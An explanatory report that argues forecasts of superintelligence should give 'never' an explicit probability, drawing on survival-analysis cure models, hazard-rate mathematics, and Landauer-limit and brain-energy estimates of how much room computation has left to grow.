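# Could superintelligence never arrive? The case for giving "never" a real probability

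## What it would mean for superintelligence never to arrive

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human at nearly everything people use their minds for. Most writing on the subject concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning software, although an enhanced biological brain could in principle qualify too. People who forecast when superintelligence will arrive usually name a year or a range of years, which assumes that it will arrive. It may never arrive, so a complete forecast has to give that outcome some probability, even if a tiny one.

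AI is progressing rapidly. By late 2026, AI systems had proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and had moved a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists these examples among others. But nobody has yet built a superintelligence in any of the usual senses of the word.

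### What would count

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used a similar definition, but set the comparison with "the best human brains" and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields that matter. It left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

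Bostrom's definition leaves out large organisations of people, but Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind require a superintelligence to outperform them on virtually all tasks. As a rough test, it should reliably do better on a single problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The test limits the experts' technology because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and no machine could ever beat them.

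Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a person, but definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues mean AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many rival definitions, including one that requires AI to be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Because the definitions vary so much, people can reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines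 will still not rule the world*, hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Whether superintelligence ever arrives also depends on how it is defined. Suppose AI progress stops for good at a system that far outthinks every individual scientist, lawyer and engineer, but cannot match what 20,000 specialists achieve together in a decade. Superintelligence has then arrived by Bostrom's definition but not by DeepMind's. In general, a stricter definition makes "never" more probable, because every future that fails to meet a looser definition also fails to meet a stricter one. The two definitions are not perfectly nested, however. A million coordinated copies of a human-level AI might outperform the experts in DeepMind's definition, while someone could argue that the copies are more like a company than an intellect and so don't meet Bostrom's. This report uses Bostrom's 2014 wording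 below, which makes "never" harder to defend.

### Timelines, and what a single year hides

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated kind of AI first exists. In conversation, people usually reduce it to one number, as in "I have a two-year timeline". Koby Lewis (2026) points out in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* that such a number could mean several things. Most often it is probably the median, the date by which arrival becomes more likely than not. It could also be an average over only the futures in which AGI arrives. Some people mean the mode, the single most likely year.

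A forecast summarised as a single year can cover a wide range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI very soon. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, which left at least a 10% chance for dates after 2050.

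Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is even wider. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology.

The last tenth of Ord's probability, beyond 100 years, might consist of arrivals in 2150 or 2400, or of futures in which transformative AI never arrives, and his range would look the same in either case. Lewis suggests that people who think the probability of never is more than negligible should state it next to their headline number. A published range does at least limit that probability, because "never" can't be more likely than "not within 100 years", which includes it. If Ord's range covers every outcome, his probability of never for transformative AI is therefore at most 10%. That limit doesn't carry over to superintelligence,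 which could be a good deal harder to reach than the AI Ord had in mind.

### Impossible, unreachable, unbuilt

Superintelligence could be impossible, so that nothing anyone might build would qualify. It could be possible but unreachable, because working out how to build it or running it would take more effort or resources than anyone will ever be able to supply. Or it could be achievable but never built, because development stops first and never resumes. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to the probability that superintelligence never arrives.

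Bostrom himself allowed for failures of this sort. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how in 2009 he made a "posthuman" future depend on two conditions, which he thought likely but not certain: superintelligence has to be technically feasible, and current trends in technology have to continue.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible, "not merely distant or difficult", and if machines cannot reach the human level, they cannot greatly exceed it either. They argue that computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce only what a person or a training procedure has modelled. Human intelligence comes from a complex system embedded in a changing environment, and such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history does not settle down to the average over all possible histories.

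A gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances, illustrates non-ergodicity. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% per round, because the typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning faces a far worse mismatch of this general kind. A model learns from past data, but the future comes from a different distribution, so good performance in training does not guarantee good performance later. In their view, faster hardware would not help, because an adequate model is missing.

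The weak point is the step from "no guarantee" to "never". A system can work well in new situations without a theorem guaranteeing it. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that the brain is a physical system and that it copes with non-ergodic surroundings without preparation, so at least one physical system already does this. Their conclusion therefore requires that engineers cannot build another by any route, including training procedures whose results nobody fully understands. They claim this, but the statistical argument does not establish it. A superintelligence also would not have to reproduce human behaviour to surpass it.

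Something can be possible in theory and still out of reach. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Kolokolova, Rich and colleagues (2024) are willing to treat human cognition as a form of computation, but they object to inferring that building it is practically feasible. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", which means roughly that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could supply them. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof. If the result held for every way of building such a system, the system would be possible in principle, but nobody would ever manage to build it.

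Superintelligence would never arrive if governments imposed a worldwide ban and never lifted it, or if a catastrophe from some other cause permanently ended technological civilisation. Most of the well-known proposals, however, are for a delay rather than a permanent ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that regards the technology as an extinction risk, proposes halting dangerous work only until it can go ahead safely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit where Kokotajlo works, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, and its researchers think that people can slow it down but can't prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the treaty they propose has no end date, but even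 they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A delay would become permanent only if it outlasted everyone's ability or wish to end it.

### Claims that sound like "never"

People most often confuse "never" with "not this century". Imagine two forecasters who both give superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, with the same probability for each year. One puts the remaining 30% on the following few centuries, and the other puts it on never. Their forecasts differ only after 2100, so no observation before then will show which of them was right. An argument that progress will be slow supports both forecasts equally. To favour the second, it would also have to show that progress eventually stops.

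People also make the opposite mistake of treating an argument that something is possible as if it showed when it will happen. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility can at best show what will happen if people want it to happen, and even then they do not show when. Fisher and Severini likewise treat the possibility of non-biological intelligence and the time frame of a prediction as separate disputes.

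The claim that today's methods won't produce superintelligence is also different from "never". *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out twenty-three structural constraints on general intelligence and concludes that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, because progress on one level is not automatically progress on the others. Someone could accept this and still expect several advances together to produce AGI. Genewein and colleagues allow that the current approach to AI may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, and they list a change of approach as a separate route to superintelligence. Computing hardware has changed approach more than once, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, while its power kept growing. A dead end for large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would be some evidence for "never", since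 it would remove the route that currently looks most promising. How strong that evidence is would depend on how many other routes there are and how long people keep trying them.

### Why it matters over decades

The probability of never hardly matters for many plans. A plan that takes effect by a fixed date depends on the chance that superintelligence arrives before that date, not on what happens afterwards. Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That figure stays the same whether the later part of his timeline contains arrivals in 2200 or no arrival at all.

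The chance that superintelligence never arrives matters a great deal for decisions whose consequences have no end date, and a halt to AI development is the clearest case. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, counting only the interests of people now alive. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. On these assumptions, a pause that might become permanent is far worse than one that reliably ends, so anyone considering a pause has to estimate the chance that it becomes permanent.

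The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. For someone who gives weight to all future generations, extinction is a vastly greater loss and delay matters relatively little. Bostrom cites his own earlier work showing that very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Even in his present model, never launching is best when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

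All of this assumes that superintelligence can be built. If it is impossible or unreachable, neither the 1,400 years nor the risk was ever a real possibility. The roughly 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts against waiting would then be a problem for ordinary medicine, and money set aside in the hope of a superintelligent cure would be better spent there.

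## How a forecast can include a probability of never

A timeline can be drawn as a curve that shows, for every date, the probability that superintelligence has arrived by then. The curve can rise or stay flat, but it cannot fall. It climbs towards 100% only if superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually. Otherwise it levels off lower down, and the remaining gap is the probability of never. For example, a forecaster might give superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, 80% by 2100 and 90% by 2500, and think that it will never arrive if it hasn't by then. That forecaster's curve stays at 90% after 2500, which leaves a 10% probability of never.

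Statisticians give an event that never happens an infinite waiting time (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017, *Cure models in survival analysis*). They call the resulting distribution improper or defective because the probabilities of all the finite dates add up to less than 1, but it is still a valid forecast.

Any such forecast has two parts. One is the probability of never, *p*. The other is the conditional timeline, *C*(*t*), which is the chance of arrival by time *t* on the assumption that arrival happens at some point. The chance of arrival by time *t*, with nothing assumed, is then

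*F*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × *C*(*t*).

As *t* grows, *C*(*t*) approaches 1 and *F*(*t*) approaches 1 − *p*. Two people can therefore agree on *C* and still disagree about how likely superintelligence is to ever arrive.

### What happens to the average and the median

To find an average arrival date, a forecaster multiplies each date by its probability and adds up the results. If never has any probability, even one in a million, the forecast has no finite average. As Koby Lewis points out in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, the average is infinite if never counts as a date at infinity, and undefined if it counts as no date.

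The average of the conditional timeline avoids the problem, but it can move in a misleading direction. Suppose a forecaster puts 40% on arrival in 2030 and 60% on arrival in 2130, for an average of 2090. She then reads a good argument for impossibility and moves 40 points from 2130 to never. Two thirds of the probability she still gives to arrival is now on 2030, so the conditional average drops to about 2063. It has moved 27 years earlier even though she has become much more sceptical. Her median stays at 2130 because her curve still passes 50% in that year.

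Medians and other percentiles survive because they depend only on where the curve crosses a given height. The overall median is the time *m* at which *F*(*m*) = 0.5. Substituting the formula above gives (1 − *p*) × *C*(*m*) = 0.5, and so

*C*(*m*) = 0.5/(1 − *p*).

With a 10% chance of never, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, so the overall median is the 55.6th percentile of the conditional timeline, a little later than that timeline's median. With a 50% chance of never, the right-hand side is 1, so there is no finite median unless the conditional timeline has a date by which arrival is certain. If the chance of never is above 50%, no conditional timeline gives a finite median.

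By the same reasoning, any percentile *q* of the overall forecast is the *q*/(1 − *p*) quantile of the conditional timeline. As *p* rises, the highest percentiles are the first to stop having a date. The table below assumes a conditional timeline in which the average wait is 20 years and the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same however long the wait has already been.

| Probability of never | Overall median | Overall 90th percentile |
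|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.9 years | 46 years |
| 5% | 14.9 years | 59 years |
| 10% | 16.2 years | none |
| 20% | 19.6 years | none |
| 40% | 35.8 years | none |
| 49% | 78.6 years | none |
| 50% | none | none |

A modest probability of never hardly moves the median, so it is hard to infer that probability from a median. In this example, going from 0% to 10% adds a little over two years, which is much less than the usual disagreement between forecasters. The upper percentiles are more informative. A comment on Toby Ord's essay for Forethought gives the AI Futures Project's ranges for superintelligence, with a 90th percentile of 2195 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2165 for Eli Lifland. As with Ord's own range, this means each of them gives never a probability of at most 10%, unless the ranges assume that superintelligence eventually arrives.

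### Adding up the hazard

So far *p* has been a number that the forecaster simply picks. It can also come out of a view about how the chance of arrival changes from year to year. The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the chance of arrival per year at time *t*, given that arrival has not happened yet. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence has still not arrived by time *t*. Over a short interval d*t*, that chance loses a fraction *h*(*t*) d*t* of its value, so d*S*/d*t* = −*h*(*t*) *S*(*t*). Solving this equation gives *S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*)), where *H*(*t*) is all the hazard added up between now and *t*. Letting *t* run to infinity gives the rule

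P(never) = exp(−total hazard over all future time).

Each unit of hazard multiplies the chance of non-arrival by 1/e, or about 0.37. If the total future hazard is a finite number θ, the probability of never is therefore exp(−θ). If the total is infinite, arrival is certain. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) sets out the finite result for medical data. A 10% probability of never implies a total future hazard of about 2.3, and a 1% probability implies about 4.6.

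Whether the total is finite depends on how the hazard behaves in the long run. Three forecasts that all start at 5% a year illustrate this.

If the hazard stays at 5% for ever, the total grows by 0.05 every year without limit, and the probability of never is zero.

If the hazard after *t* years is 1/(20 + *t*), it starts at 1/20 and falls over time. The total hazard then grows only logarithmically, but it still grows without limit, so the probability of never is again zero. The chance that superintelligence has not arrived after *t* years is 20/(20 + *t*).

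If the hazard shrinks as 5% × e^(−*t*/20), it falls by almost two thirds every 20 years. Summed over all time, it comes to 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the probability of never is e^(−1), or about 37%.

| Years from now | Not arrived: constant 5% | Not arrived: falling as 1/*t* | Not arrived: shrinking as e^(−*t*/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 37% | 50% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 17% | 37% |
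| 1,000 | practically 0% | 2% | 37% |
| For ever | 0% | 0% | 37% |

A falling hazard therefore leaves a real chance of never only if it falls fast enough. Exponential decay is fast enough, and so is a fall proportional to 1/*t*². If the hazard starts at 5% in year 20 of the count and falls as 1/*t*², the total hazard from then on is also exactly 1.

An exponentially decaying hazard gives a known distribution, the defective Gompertz. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (Peres, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) gives the probability of never as exp(−α/β), where α is the starting hazard and β is the rate at which it decays. The result is very sensitive to β. If the starting hazard stays at 5% but decays over 10 years instead of 20, the chance of never rises to 61%. Over 40 years it is 14%, and over 100 years 0.7%. An ordinary Gompertz distribution has a rising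 hazard and makes the event certain. *Regression modeling for cure factors on uterine cancer data* (2025) uses one formula for both versions, with a parameter that can be positive or negative, so the sign of a single fitted number determines whether "never" has any probability. A forecaster who fitted this curve to a few decades of AI progress would be letting a recent slowdown or speed-up determine the forecast for all future time.

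The hazard in a forecast can fall for more than one reason. The real chance of success per year may decline because funding runs out or the remaining problems get harder. Or the chance per year may be steady if superintelligence is possible, but the forecaster isn't sure that it is. Each year without superintelligence would then make the forecaster more inclined to think it impossible, and the hazard in the forecast would fall even though nothing about the research had changed.

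### A long tail is not a chance of never

An event that is certain to happen can still have an infinite average waiting time, so an infinite average does not imply that the event may never happen. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, then waits 2 years if that took one toss, 4 years if it took two, 8 years if it took three, and so on. The coin eventually lands tails with probability 1, so the wait is certain to end. But the average wait is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + …, which equals 1 + 1 + 1 + … and grows without limit. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) discusses the same sum in the St Petersburg paradox, a lottery that pays in dollars instead of years.

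The Pareto distribution is the standard smooth example. Under it, the chance that a quantity exceeds *x* is (θ/*x*)^α, where θ is the smallest possible value and α is the shape parameter. For any α above zero, this chance approaches zero as *x* grows, so the cumulative curve approaches 100% and the probability of never is zero. But if α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The 1/*t* forecast in the table is a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and θ = 20, counted from year 20. It has a median of 20 years, an infinite average and a zero probability of never.

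Forecasters of AI use distributions like this, including Pareto models of how much research a problem needs. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecast of AGI for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, uses a hazard that eventually falls roughly as 1/*t*. Such a model by itself makes AGI certain eventually, so Davidson separately gives a starting weight of 10%, in the central case, to AGI being impossible.

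The difference between a long tail and never can be purely theoretical. With θ = 20 and α = 0.1, the chance of non-arrival is still about 67% after 1,000 years and 34% after a million, yet the probability of never is exactly zero. It is zero only on the assumption that the search goes on forever. If the search can last at most *T* years, all the probability in the tail beyond *T* becomes probability of never. For the 1/*t* forecast, a limit of 1,000 years creates a 2% chance of never, and a limit of 100 years creates a 17% chance. A forecaster who says that superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually is making a claim about how long people, or whatever succeeds them, will keep trying, as well as about how hard the problem is.

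Chen and Wang advise statisticians to consider methods based on ranking observations instead of averaging them when an infinite average can't be ruled out. Percentiles are such a method, so they are also the safer summary for a long-tailed timeline. The problem with averages is easy to miss because any finite set of observed waiting times has a finite average, but that average may not stabilize as more observations come in.

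### Cure models and the limits of waiting

Since the middle of the twentieth century, medical statisticians have modeled events that never happen to some people. For example, some cancer patients never relapse after treatment. A cure model describes the whole group of patients with the formula above, where *p* is the cured share and *C*(*t*) describes relapse among everyone else. Amico and Van Keilegom list uses outside medicine, such as modeling unemployed people who never find another job and machines that never fail.

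Nobody observes a "never". When a study ends or a patient drops out, the record may show only that the patient had not relapsed by then. Statisticians call such a record censored. Amico and Van Keilegom simulated an example in which 40% of the records were censored but only 32% of the subjects were cured. The other 8% of subjects would have had the event later.

Researchers plot the estimated share of patients who have not yet relapsed, which drops with each relapse, and look for a plateau. If the line falls and then stays flat for a long time, the height of the flat part is an estimate of the cured share. Amico and Van Keilegom show this with 286 breast cancer patients. The line levelled off near 60% and stayed flat for about 2,770 days, more than seven years. They also had strong medical evidence for a cure, because some breast cancer patients are known never to relapse.

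A plateau estimates the cured share correctly only if the study lasts long enough for every patient who will relapse to do so. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the study stops earlier, cured patients and late relapsers are "observationally indistinguishable". Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have not relapsed when a five-year study ends. All 40 could be cured, or they could all relapse later, in year six or year sixty. Any cured share between 0% and 40% fits the data equally well, so the study gives only an upper limit.

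Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. An unknown is identifiable if unlimited data could determine its value. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001), in *Identifiability of cure models*, worked out conditions for two common kinds of cure model, and Hanin and Huang (2014), in *Identifiability of cure models revisited*, extended the results to larger classes of models and corrected errors in the earlier literature. A cure model can be identifiable in theory if the analyst assumes that the relapse times of uncured patients follow a standard family of curves, because only one combination of cured share and relapse curve then produces a given overall curve. But this result requires the complete curve, out to infinity, and a real study covers only the beginning of it, so the analyst has to rely on the assumed shape for the rest.

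Putter and Andersen think that researchers often trust such extrapolation too much. They generated artificial data for 5,000 patients, all of whom would eventually relapse, so the true cured share was zero. The hazard of relapse rose and fell, nearly reaching zero at regular intervals, and they ended the follow-up during one of these lulls. The standard tests indicated that there was a plateau and that the follow-up was long enough. The fitted cure model put the cured share at 56% in one half of the sample and 54% in the other. When they extended the follow-up to the next lull, the tests gave the same results, but the estimated cured share fell to about 25%.

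They admit that the waves look contrived, but a technology that advances in bursts could produce a similar pattern. A quiet decade would look like the start of a plateau whether or not another burst was coming. They also object that the usual condition for sufficient follow-up requires a last possible date for relapses, which hardly any of the popular formulas for relapse times have. The equivalent for superintelligence would be a year after which we could be confident that, if it had not yet arrived, it never would, and nobody has a good argument for any particular year.

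Forecasters of superintelligence also have much less evidence than doctors, who can watch hundreds of patients and learn the shape of the curve from those who relapse. Forecasters have only one history, in which superintelligence has not arrived. The 1/*t* forecast gives a 50% chance that it still won't have arrived after 20 years, and the exponential forecast gives 53%. Telling the two forecasts apart by counting how often superintelligence had arrived by year 20 would take around a thousand reruns of history, even though the 1/*t* forecast implies that it is certain to arrive eventually and the exponential forecast gives a 37% chance that it never will.

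Putter and Andersen recommend asking what happens to the patients who don't relapse, instead of estimating a value at infinity. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had a bone marrow transplant, a cure model suggested that the older ones were slightly more likely to be cured. Putter and Andersen found a more plausible explanation when they counted death as a separate outcome, which statisticians call a competing risk. Older patients more often died in remission, before they could relapse.

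For superintelligence, the main competing risk is an event that ends development permanently. If arrival has a constant hazard *a* and a permanent stop has a constant hazard *c*, the probability that the stop comes first is *c*/(*a* + *c*). If *a* is 5% a year and *c* is 0.5% a year, superintelligence never arrives in about 9% of futures. If *a* is ten times lower, at 0.5% a year, that share rises to 50%. Slower progress makes "never" more likely here only because it leaves more time for something else to end development. The formula assumes that superintelligence is possible and within reach, so any chance that it isn't raises the probability of "never" further.

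## Whether thermodynamics or energy supply rules superintelligence out

If a superintelligence needed more energy than anyone could ever supply, it would never arrive. Every computer turns the energy it uses into heat, and physicists know the minimum heat that erasing information must release, so part of this argument is arithmetic. The harder part is estimating how much computation a superintelligence would need.

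### The Landauer limit

A bit is a piece of memory with two possible states, 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0, whatever it held before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

A box containing a single gas molecule can serve as the bit. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To erase the bit without knowing its value, someone can remove the partition, so that the molecule may be anywhere, and then slide a piston in from the right until only the left half is free. At temperature *T*, a gas of one molecule in a volume *v* exerts a pressure of k_B *T*/*v*, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Compressing it slowly from the full volume *V* to *V*/2 takes the work

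*W* = ∫ (k_B *T*/*v*) d*v*, from *V*/2 to *V*, = k_B *T* ln 2.

The temperature has not changed, so the molecule has the same average energy as before, and all the work leaves the box as heat. No other procedure can release less heat, because erasure turns two equally likely states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k_B ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, and at temperature *T* that takes at least k_B *T* ln 2 of heat.

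At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits at that limit.

Researchers usually count AI computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts erasures into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit of about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule therefore allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, roughly three million times below that limit.

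Real circuits erase many more bits per FLOP than the ten an ideal circuit would. But even at 1,000 erasures per FLOP, chips could become 30,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The controlled-NOT gate, for example, takes two bits *a* and *b*, leaves *a* unchanged, and flips *b* if *a* is 1. Applying it twice restores the original pair. Since the gate erases nothing, the limit sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

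A long reversible computation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would produce the heat that reversible computing is meant to avoid. The physicist Charles Bennett found that the machine can avoid erasing them by copying out the final answer and then running the computation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state.

Reversible computing also has physical limits. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, analyse a machine that uses controlled-NOT gates to copy information into blank memory. In theory the copying can release arbitrarily little heat, but the heat approaches zero only as the copying time grows without limit. The machine also needs a supply of blank memory, and clearing used memory releases the usual k_B *T* ln 2 of heat per bit. Anders Sandberg, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, adds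 that every machine makes errors, and that correcting them requires erasing bits. Reversible computing could still raise the ceiling, but nobody knows by how much, and the estimates below leave it out.

Takahashi and Hayashi also derive a limit on learning. A system that reuses its memory can gain at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits of knowledge about its environment per joule of heat. At that rate, learning 10^15 bits would take about three millionths of a joule. For comparison, they estimate that the larger of two existing language models compressed a fixed body of text better than the smaller one by about 0.1 bits for each additional joule used to train it. This is lower than the limit by a factor of around 10^21, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 0.1 depends on how much text the test includes. The researchers conclude that the diminishing returns in today's AI training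 come from algorithms and engineering losses, not from thermodynamics.

### How much room is left

Forethought estimates how much further effective compute can grow in total. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more hardware, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with half as many operations doubles it.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Basis of the estimate |
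|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | comparison with human learning |
| Chip efficiency | about 2 with the present kind of chip, about 6 at the Landauer limit | FLOP per joule |
| Number of chips | about 5 with energy captured on Earth, about 14 with the Sun's whole output | share of electricity, then solar power |
| All three | about 23 on Earth, about 32 with the Sun | sum of the rows above |

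The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP and that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both, software is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner. Forethought then adds four to ten more orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best possible learning algorithm.

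Forethought uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate that present chip technology could still improve about 200-fold. For production, it assumes that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy the world captures by another 3,000, and collecting all the Sun's light could multiply it by a further billion.

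Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note leaves out human constraints, and Forethought expects that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does. The estimates are still useful for judging claims of impossibility, because they could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still leave room for much more computation. They don't show how much intelligence the extra computation would produce.

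### The brain on 20 watts

The human brain uses about 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how much computation a machine would need to match the brain. Most estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

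At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would be enough for 20 × 3 × 10^19 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which could match 600,000 brains if matching one takes 10^15 FLOP per second. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates of the computation needed to match a brain. It also shows the electricity cost of running that computation on chips that deliver 10^13 FLOP per joule, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

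| FLOP per second to match a brain | Brains per 20 watts at the limit | Power for one on current chips | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 60 million | 1 watt | $1 |
| 10^15 | 600,000 | 100 watts | $88 |
| 10^17 | 6,000 | 10 kilowatts | $8,800 |
| 10^21 | 0.6 | 100 megawatts | $88 million |

The costs assume that chips work at full speed all the time, which they rarely do, and they leave out cooling and the chips themselves. Takahashi and Hayashi assume a much lower efficiency of 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule to estimate the energy used to train the two models. At that efficiency, a brain's worth of computation at 10^15 FLOP per second would use 4 kilowatts and cost about $3,500 a year. Even the bottom row of the table shows a level of power that a large data centre uses.

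The estimates differ so widely because nobody knows which of the brain's physical processes matter for thinking. One possibility is that a machine has to model every synapse, or connection between neurons, with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical behaviour of nerve cells in detail. Sandberg's figures for this case are 100 billion neurons, 8,000 synapses per neuron and 1.2 million FLOP per second for each synapse, or about 10^21 FLOP per second in total. At the Landauer limit this would take about 32 watts, so by this measure the brain is already close to the best that an ordinary, irreversible computer could do.

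But a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces much of the same behaviour with 13 FLOP per time step instead of 1,200. Sandberg also considers the case where only the signals that neurons fire matter. In one simple model, each signal loses about one bit of information. If each neuron fires once a second, the brain loses 10^11 bits a second, which would take less than a billionth of a watt at the limit. By this measure, the brain uses almost 10^11 times more energy than it has to.

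Much of the brain's energy goes to maintaining its cells rather than to signalling. According to Sandberg, maintaining resting voltage takes 28% of the energy in neurons and another 10% in the glial cells that support them. Firing takes about 13%, and releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry signals between cells, together with moving calcium, takes about 1%. The brain has so little energy available that only about 1% of its neurons can fire at the same time. A computer would not have to feed living cells or get all its energy from food.

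The brain shows that matter can produce human-level intelligence on 20 watts, but not that anything can be much more intelligent. Organisations of people are partial evidence that something can. The brains of 20,000 experts, the number in DeepMind's test, use 400 kilowatts, and a machine with the same energy efficiency and ten times the speed would use 4 megawatts. Physics therefore doesn't rule out a system at roughly that level, although someone would still have to work out how to build it.

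### Possible but too expensive

Superintelligence could be physically possible and still be too expensive to build. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, an online essay, combines two assumptions. The author is 90% confident that reversible computing is impractical and that computation therefore requires a minimum amount of energy. He is about 80% confident that intelligence grows more slowly than the computation behind it. If raising an AI's ability by a few points takes ten times the power, people will eventually stop paying for improvements.

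The essay puts the minimum price of 10^22 FLOP at about €1. A commenter correctly objected that this figure rests on current technology. At the Landauer limit, 10^22 FLOP would take about 330 joules, which costs around a thousandth of a cent. The second assumption may still hold, but it doesn't establish where on the curve extra points stop being worth buying, and nothing indicates that this happens near human intelligence.

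Another commenter claimed that a computer could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. Such a computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $20 an hour. That is above most minimum wages, so the claim holds only if electricity costs 3 or 4 cents. But a superintelligence would be worth far more than the minimum wage, and at $20 an hour it would cost less than many lawyers and engineers.

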